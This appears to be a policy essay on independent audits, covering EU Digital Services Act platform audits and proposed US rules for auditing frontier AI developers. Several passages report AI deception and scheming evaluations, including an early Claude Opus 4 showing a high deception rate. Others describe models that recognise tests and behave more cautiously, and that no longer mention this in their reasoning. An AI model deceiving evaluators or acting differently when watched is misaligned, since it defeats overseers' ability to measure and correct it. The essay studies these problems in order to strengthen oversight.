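The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of every online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as in a financial audit. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each of the platform's legal duties, such as its duty to explain why it removed a post. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the effects of their recommendation algorithms on public debate and health.

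The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, which came out in late 2024 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). KPMG (2026) compared the opinions in the first two rounds of audits.

| Opinions on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
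| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 21 platforms that published audits in the second round received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. These auditors therefore criticise their clients much more readily than financial auditors do, even though the clients pay them.

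The drop in negative opinions from 11% to 6% could reflect better compliance, more withheld opinions, or both. The three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out duties on which the auditor withheld an opinion. If an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, the negative share falls even if the platform hasn't changed.

### Opinions that auditors withheld

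Auditors of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have often withheld opinions on the duties where readers most needed one. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that, in many cases, they should not give an opinion on a duty while the European Commission is investigating the platform over it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok.

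The auditors explained that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that the law makes no exception for duties under investigation, and notes that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' concern is reasonable, but someone else might know more in any audit, and an auditor can still give an opinion on the evidence it has and warn readers about the investigation. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

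FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, showed that an auditor could give an opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating. FTI gave negative opinions on some of X's duties on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. In one case X said it had done a separate assessment but couldn't produce it.

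X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO for the second round, and BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons to switch, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors. But because BDO belonged to the industry group, X could easily predict that it would not issue a negative opinion on those duties, which makes the switch look like opinion shopping. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

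### Breaches the Commission found later

The best test of these audits would be whether the Commission later found platforms in breach of duties that auditors had said they met. But so far, its best-known cases mostly involve platforms whose auditors had withheld an opinion.

| Platform | First-round opinion on systemic risk | Later action by the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AliExpress | Withheld by KPMG | €550 million fine over illegal products, July 2026 |
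| TikTok | Withheld by KPMG | Preliminary finding against its recommendation algorithm, November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Withheld by EY | Preliminary finding over scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| X | Partly negative, by FTI | €120 million fine over transparency duties, December 2025 |

The AliExpress fine is the largest under the law so far (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The findings against TikTok and Meta are not final, and Meta can still contest the one against it. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the app draws users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it describes a risk that remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments, while scam advertisements appeared on users' screens billions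 of times.

An auditor who withholds an opinion because of a public investigation tells readers only what they could already have read in the news. An auditor willing to examine Meta's risk assessments in 2024 might have pointed out the weakness two years before the Commission did. These cases don't show, however, that auditors wrongly passed the platforms.

Pornography sites may provide a clearer test. *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat* (Urfi, 2026) reported in November that large sites were negotiating with the European Commission to avoid bigger fines over age checks that users can get around too easily. The Commission opened an investigation into Stripchat and three other sites in 2025. If it establishes that Stripchat broke a duty its auditor said it had met, the auditor's opinion on that duty would be a false clean opinion.

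### What a positive opinion on a platform covered

Even where auditors gave an opinion, they often avoided deciding what the law required. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criterion and, where the law was vague, sometimes added "management's definition". For example, Meta defined "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. A positive opinion could therefore mean little more than that Meta had followed its own reading of the law.

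Albert found that the auditors took a similar approach to systemic risk, mostly checking whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks. Platforms must do an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but they didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one. Michael Power described a similar pattern, in which auditors examine the paperwork instead of the activity.

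EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in their reports that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. These algorithms are one of the main sources of systemic risk, but a reader who saw only a positive opinion on that risk could easily miss this exclusion.

Auditors could have done more. FTI, for example, ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms of service were clear enough, and stated the standard it applied. Holznagel suggests sending a platform many reports of illegal posts and measuring how it responds. But he credits the audits with revealing the platforms' internal definitions, which outsiders can now criticise.

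### Outside evaluations of frontier models

Frontier developers have used outside evaluators without a law like New York's requiring them to. METR, a non-profit, tests whether models can do long tasks, such as AI research, on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Government institutes and specialists in biology or computer security also test models.

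The developers' own view appears in Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include leading developers. It distinguishes three kinds of outside work:

- In confirmation, outsiders repeat some of the developer's tests or review its methods and reasoning.
- In robustness testing, they use their own methods, for example by trying to get around the model's safeguards.
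- In supplementation, they bring in skills the developer lacks and help it design its tests.

Only the first two resemble an audit. An evaluator that helps design a developer's tests and later vouches for the results is checking its own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal ones. It wants evaluators to get only the minimum information they need, so that they can't leak trade secrets or the model itself. Leaks are a legitimate concern, since a stolen model could do great harm. But a developer that decides what evaluators need can also keep them from finding an embarrassing problem.

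#### Pay and time

Payment for outside evaluations varies, and the Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the unsolved problems. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but developers have given it computing credits and free access to models, and it depends on their goodwill for that access.

Evaluators sometimes have little time to test a model. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. A rushed evaluator is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, because finding out what a model can do often takes many attempts.

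#### Access and publication

Most outside assessments use only public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deeper access usually comes under a private contract, which can restrict what the evaluator publishes. METR saw sensitive information for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, so OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval.

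Developers may be willing to go further. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as its own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

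Two critics responded in Krywko's Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Both worries fit the evidence from accounting. But evaluators working at a distance see less, and Chiodo says evaluators need access to people more than to documents. One safeguard would be to have someone other than the developer settle disputes about what to remove.

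#### Effects on releases

There is little public evidence that outside findings change releases. The best-known example is in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model, found a high rate of deception, and advised against releasing it even within Anthropic. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Its own staff had also been studying the early version, so readers can't tell how much Apollo's advice mattered.

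Other findings may have delayed a release without the public knowing. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often evaluators object, let alone how often they are right. Some critical findings do become public. In October 2026, METR publicly reported gaps it had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

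### Why AI safety claims are harder to audit than accounts

Accounting rules define when a company may count a sale as income, but no comparable rule defines how much help with a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous to release, or how hard an evaluator must try to draw that help out. If one evaluator gives a model an hour and basic tools, it might complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. If another spends a week improving the instructions and tools, the same model might complete 40%. Both reports would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would underestimate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare.

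#### Tests that may not measure the risk

An auditor who confirms a bank balance is checking what the accounts describe, but an AI evaluator usually has to measure something related to the danger rather than the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of this problem for reviewers to look for. Hacking exercises may test whether a model can solve puzzles rather than whether it can break into a company's network, and questions about viruses may test general knowledge of microbiology rather than the practical skills needed to make a weapon.

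An evaluator could confirm that a developer reported a test score correctly, and the developer's conclusion about safety could still be wrong. A model that answers questions about viruses well may be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work, so its score would overstate the risk. A model may also do badly on an exam but be very helpful to an expert.

An evaluation that finds no danger is also weak evidence that there is none. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may discover the most dangerous ways around a model's safeguards only after release, when many more people are trying.

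#### Models that change after the report

Safety reports go out of date faster than audit opinions because developers keep changing their models. Even at release, a model may differ from the version tested, as it did when Apollo evaluated Claude Opus 4.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Software would monitor smaller changes between reviews. Readers would know when a report had expired, but they would still have to wait for a new one.

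#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank balance, which stays the same when an auditor checks it, a model may behave differently during a test. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this, which makes the effect harder for evaluators to spot.

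A modest change in a model's behaviour during testing can undermine the test. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests from ordinary users but only 1% when it detects a test. An evaluator who makes 60 dangerous requests would then have a 45% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, instead of 95%.

Backchecks like those in Gujarat don't solve this problem, because a second evaluator who repeats the requests will get the same low rate if the model detects that test too. The agreement between the two evaluators will then make the result look more reliable than it is. Financial auditors have a similar problem when managers prepare for their visit, and can respond by turning up unannounced. To get the same effect, an AI evaluator has to make the test itself look like ordinary use.

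Chiodo recommends observing models when nothing signals that they are being watched, for example by examining real conversations. Steinhardt objects that a random sample of conversations doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are right, since a sample of normal use can show how often a known problem occurs but is unlikely to include a rare new attack. Evaluators could use real conversations to estimate how far behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use, though they would have to protect users' privacy.

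### Claims that auditors can check much as they check accounts

An auditor can use records, interviews and samples to check a developer's claims about what its staff did or who can open which files. Accounting firms already do similar work when they examine security controls for SOC 2 reports. The table lists hypothetical claims, starting with those closest to ordinary audit work.

| Developer's claim | Evidence for the auditor | What remains uncertain |
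| --- | --- | --- |
| Only 40 employees can copy the model | Access lists, computer logs and attempts to get in without permission | Whether a skilled attacker could get around the controls |
| We ran every test in our safety framework before release | Dated test records for the released version, compared with the framework | Whether the tests measure the danger |
| Our safety committee approved the release | Minutes, e-mails and interviews | Whether the committee made a good decision |
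| The model answered 12 of 500 dangerous requests | The full answers, the scoring rules and a repeat of some requests | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |
| The model can't seriously help anyone make a biological weapon | Test results and experts' judgement | Most of the claim |

Even a simple check of whether a developer ran its promised tests would catch a developer that skipped one to meet a launch date. The auditor should take the list of promised tests from the published framework, not from the staff who ran them, because the staff might leave out a test they skipped. The auditor also needs to confirm that the developer tested the version it released or, if it didn't, explain how the tested and released versions differed.

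An auditor could reach reasonable assurance on the first three claims with methods that accountants already use. Checking the fourth takes more technical skill, but the auditor can do it with a backcheck. For the last claim, an auditor can describe the evidence and say how convincing it is, but has no agreed standard for giving a positive opinion.

Combining all five claims under one opinion could create the same halo effect as a longer audit report. Readers might see that an accounting firm had carefully verified the access lists and assume it had verified the claim about biological weapons just as thoroughly.

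## The AI audit rules of 2026 compared with the evidence

In 2026 American politicians began writing rules for audits of frontier developers. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Illinois made yearly audits compulsory from 2028, and California passed two laws about the auditors. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these. All of these measures let the developer choose its auditor, although taking that choice away was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. They differ in what the auditor must check and who sees the result.

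### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including any risk of cyberattacks or of biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
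2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control operates as intended. EY's audit of Facebook had the same problem when it used Meta's own definition of "timely". The timetable makes this worse because some auditors may have to agree on the scope of their work before they know the standards they will check against. According to The Jerusalem Post, the companies will hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place.

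Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence, who is qualified to audit, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls could later assess them. Two developers could also keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the layers requires the company to publish anything. Outsiders may learn only that the company has hired an auditor, and it could announce that whether or not its controls work.

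The board committee is the more promising part. American audit committees were less likely to approve a dismissal that looked like opinion shopping, so independent directors sometimes protect an auditor. But the companies only "aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

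### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, applies its audit rule to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

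Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. The Act calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10. That section includes the duties to publish and follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore covers more than the framework. But it doesn't cover duties in other sections, such as reporting a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours or protecting whistleblowers. An auditor who found an unreported incident could treat it as outside the audit.

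The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. Section 10 requires the developer to describe its approach to ten topics, including identifying dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased models from theft, but sets no minimum level of safety.

The law firms also disagree about whether the state sees the full report. The audit provisions don't give it the right to. The developer must send the redacted version to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, and can apply the same redactions if they ask for access to the report. The confusion may come from another section, which exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests. That exemption would keep a full copy secret if the state obtained one some other way, such as in a lawsuit, but it doesn't require the developer to provide one.

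The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but the Act assigns no official to check those reasons.

The developer must publish the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. This is the Act's best feature, because a developer can't withhold a bad report as employers in New York could. A developer could still ask several auditors about their likely conclusions before hiring one, or pay for a private trial audit. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, which is when the 30 days start.

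The Act bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but the auditor will still hope to be rehired, and in the experiments even agents on a flat fee favoured the side they worked for. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether selling it consulting or receiving free computing credits from it would.

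The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But to protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't keep notes or copies will have few working papers for anyone to inspect later.

The Act penalizes developers but has no penalty for a careless auditor. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. The Act leaves existing legal rights in place, so a reader who relied on a false report could still try to sue the auditor for negligence.

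### Models below the computing threshold

A threshold of 10^26 operations may miss some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used less computing than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

Whether the Illinois law covers those models depends on which training Kaplan's figures include. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model. It would not cover a model with a total of 9 × 10^25, however dangerous that model was. If Kaplan's figures include all of this training, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are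 outside the definition.

Anthropic would need an audit if it had trained even one model above the computing threshold. But a developer's framework only has to cover its frontier models, so the auditor could ignore a more capable model that took less computing to train. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would need no audit. The state agency can recommend changes to the Act in its yearly report, but it can't lower the threshold.

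The federal bill has the same threshold and would let officials raise it but not lower it. They would have to take account of improvements in algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with less computing.

OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A rule based on capability would not exempt a dangerous model just because it was cheap to train. But someone would have to test a model to know whether the rule applied, and a developer that ran weak tests might wrongly conclude that it didn't.

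### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires developers to have audits but barely regulates the auditors, while California will set rules for auditors without requiring audits. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework that takes effect in January, according to the office of state Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The state will set requirements for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will gather views on what the safety standards should be.

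The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Xinhua reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If "state law" means only California law, an auditor doing the work required by Illinois or promised in the White House accord might not have to register.

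Legislators weakened AB 1405's limits on employment between auditors and clients before passing the bill. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking, discussing or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report and ask it for a job once the audit ends.

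The evidence on auditors who join their clients is mixed, so this change may do little harm in most cases. But the AI safety job market is small, and a few developers are among the main employers, so the temptation may be greater than in accounting. The final law also bars audits by anyone whose financial, business, employment or other relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That could still cover someone who had recently worked for the developer.

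AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from its independence standards. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board, which must investigate and report back. This arrangement avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but the board may have little experience judging whether someone tested an AI model properly.

### A federal bill to license verifiers

The 22 July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, contains two kinds of audit. The first closely resembles the Illinois audit but covers only whether a developer has followed its own framework. The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether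 their safety measures are adequate.

Several features of the second audit deal with problems seen elsewhere:

- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't first negotiate over the wording of a finished report.
- If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must submit a new report within seven days.
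- The government can order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.
- A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

The largest developers would still choose their verifier, and presumably pay it. Each verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which could be hard for a specialist verifier if nearly all its income came from developers.

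The bill defines adequate safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $40 billion and thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. No current test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities. A verifier that wanted to please its client could choose the lower one and defend it sincerely, as an auditor can with a low estimate of a bank's bad loans.

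Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its obligations under the law could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

The bill makes up for some of this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This penalty is strong because nobody has to prove negligence. But it also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness, much as auditors in states with stricter liability issued more warnings. And if only two or three verifiers had licences, officials might hesitate to revoke one, as regulators may with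 the Big Four.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules on the points that accounting research has studied most. The last column judges them by that research.

| | White House accord | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Judgement from the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Audited company, from the registry | Developer; the largest must choose a licensed verifier | Weak in all four, since Gujarat's plants also chose among certified auditors and often got false passes |
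| Who pays | Not stated | Developer, whatever the result | Not stated | Developer, whatever the result (yearly audit) | A flat fee helps little if the auditor hopes for repeat business |
| Rotation | None | None | None | None | A minor gap, since changing firms brought few measurable gains |
| Auditor's liability | Not mentioned | Existing law | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Near-immunity for licensed verifiers, but possible loss of licence | Liability made auditors more cautious, so immunity has a cost |
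| Inspection of auditors | None | None | Investigation of alleged violations | Licensing, and repeat assessments on government order | The worst gap in the accord and Illinois; waiting for complaints worked badly in New York |
| Publication | Not required | Redacted report | Report goes to the audited company | Redacted report; government gets full assessments of the largest developers | Compulsory publication makes it harder to hide a bad result |

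The bill is the only one of the four that would let the government routinely order a check on the auditor's work, and that power matters more than the missing rotation rules. Among rules now in force or due to take effect, Illinois has the best one on publication. But a published report is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and Illinois doesn't provide for checking the audit.

### What a clean Illinois report would mean

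Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new frontier model on a set of hacking tasks, and not to release any model that completes more than 80% of them. A new model completes 70%, and the developer releases it. The next year, an auditor finds no material deviations and reports that the developer substantially complied with Section 10.

The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods, list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign it. A reader can reasonably conclude that the developer has a framework covering the required topics and probably ran the tests it promised. That conclusion is stronger if the methods section shows that the auditor examined test records for the released version rather than mainly interviewing staff.

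The reader can't conclude that 80% was a sensible limit, or that the tasks measure the ability to attack a real company. The developer could have raised the limit from 60% the month before the release. The Act allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so a reader should compare the framework with the previous year's version.

The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, so a finding of "substantially complied" might follow months of testing or a much lighter review. A report with no visible deviations might have some in the redacted parts. It may also leave out the developer's best model if that model is below the computing threshold.

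A hypothetical example shows how little a compliance audit can reveal about safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer follows its framework, and that its models have a 50% chance of being acceptably safe if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the models are acceptably safe is then 44% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% if the reader knew that the developer followed its framework.

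Suppose the auditor gives a clean report to 98% of developers that follow their frameworks and 20% of those that don't. A clean report then raises the chance that this developer follows its framework from 80% to 95%, which is useful. But it raises the chance that the developer's models are acceptably safe only from 44% to 49%, and a perfect auditor could raise it only to 50%. To learn more about safety, the reader needs evidence on whether the framework is strong enough.

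A report that describes material deviations is more useful. The Act requires the auditor to explain the deviations and, where applicable, recommend improvements. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer broke its framework, which gives the developer a reason to follow the framework, but also to prefer an auditor who considers few deviations material.

### Proposals for stronger audits

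The four assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, which would help readers tell a light review from a deep one. An Illinois audit in which the developer controlled every document and banned notes would probably rank low, even if the auditor found no deviations. But the levels don't measure how well the auditor worked, so a careless auditor with excellent access could still produce a poor report.

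Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee audit firms. This proposal has the strongest support from accounting, where PCAOB inspections improved audits. California's registry could become one if the agency examined files without waiting for a complaint. Under the federal bill, the Department of Commerce could fill this role, though political leaders could weaken its oversight through appointments and budgets, as critics fear is happening at the PCAOB.

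Their paper includes an appendix on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Paying auditors from a central pool is the arrangement with the best evidence, because Gujarat did this. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the state appoint the auditors. An auditor might still need the developer's goodwill later, but the developer could no longer punish the auditor by hiring another one the next year.

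AEF-1, a more modest standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum could strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. An evaluator that refuses a gag clause alone may lose the work to a rival, but that is less likely if its rivals refuse too. But evaluators can also use shared rules to protect themselves, as the accounting firms did when their industry group advised withholding opinions on platforms under investigation. A standard written by evaluators therefore needs input from the people who rely on their reports.

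Another proposal is an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire specialists quickly and update its rules without waiting for new legislation. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, and the SEC supervises it. A body with six powerful members could struggle to discipline any of them. American audit firms policed each other until Congress replaced that system after Enron. An AI version of FINRA would need a government supervisor with the power to overrule it.

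### Objections to the new rules

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's bills. According to Xinhua, the group argued that the state was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, so companies could face conflicting rules. The objection is strongest for technical tests. If a legislature had fixed a list of hacking tasks in 2024, newer models might have completed them all, and the results would no longer show which models were more dangerous.

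It is weaker for rules about independence, records and publication, which accountants have had for decades and which don't depend on the latest model. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards don't specify how to test a frontier model. Without further guidance, each auditor will have to decide what counts as good practice, and developers can choose an auditor whose answer they like. The Act does reduce the risk of conflicting rules by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, if one exists.

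Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, but the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford one. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem than cost under these rules. If six companies met the federal bill's highest threshold, verifiers would have to produce at least 12 full assessments a year, on top of six compliance audits. If demand grows faster than the supply of experts, more of the audits may only check paperwork.

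Developers also worry about leaks, and the federal bill addresses that concern better than Illinois does. In assessments of the largest developers, security restrictions on the verifier must be narrowly tailored, and the report must describe any material limits on access. The verifier must keep its supporting materials for at least five years so someone can check the work later. The government can also review a redaction that seems too broad.

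Some critics of private audits would prefer the government to test models itself. Government testers aren't paid by developers and may know about threats that private evaluators don't. But Forlini reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models before release (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to make the framework public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

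If neither the criteria nor the results are public, outsiders can't tell whether a released model did well, did badly or was tested only briefly. The government may want American developers to succeed, which would give it a reason to be lenient. Testing a model before release also doesn't show whether the company follows its safety framework for the rest of the year, which an auditor could check. Government tests would be more useful to auditors and their readers if officials published the methods that are safe to disclose and let an outside body compare the government's results with those of private evaluators.
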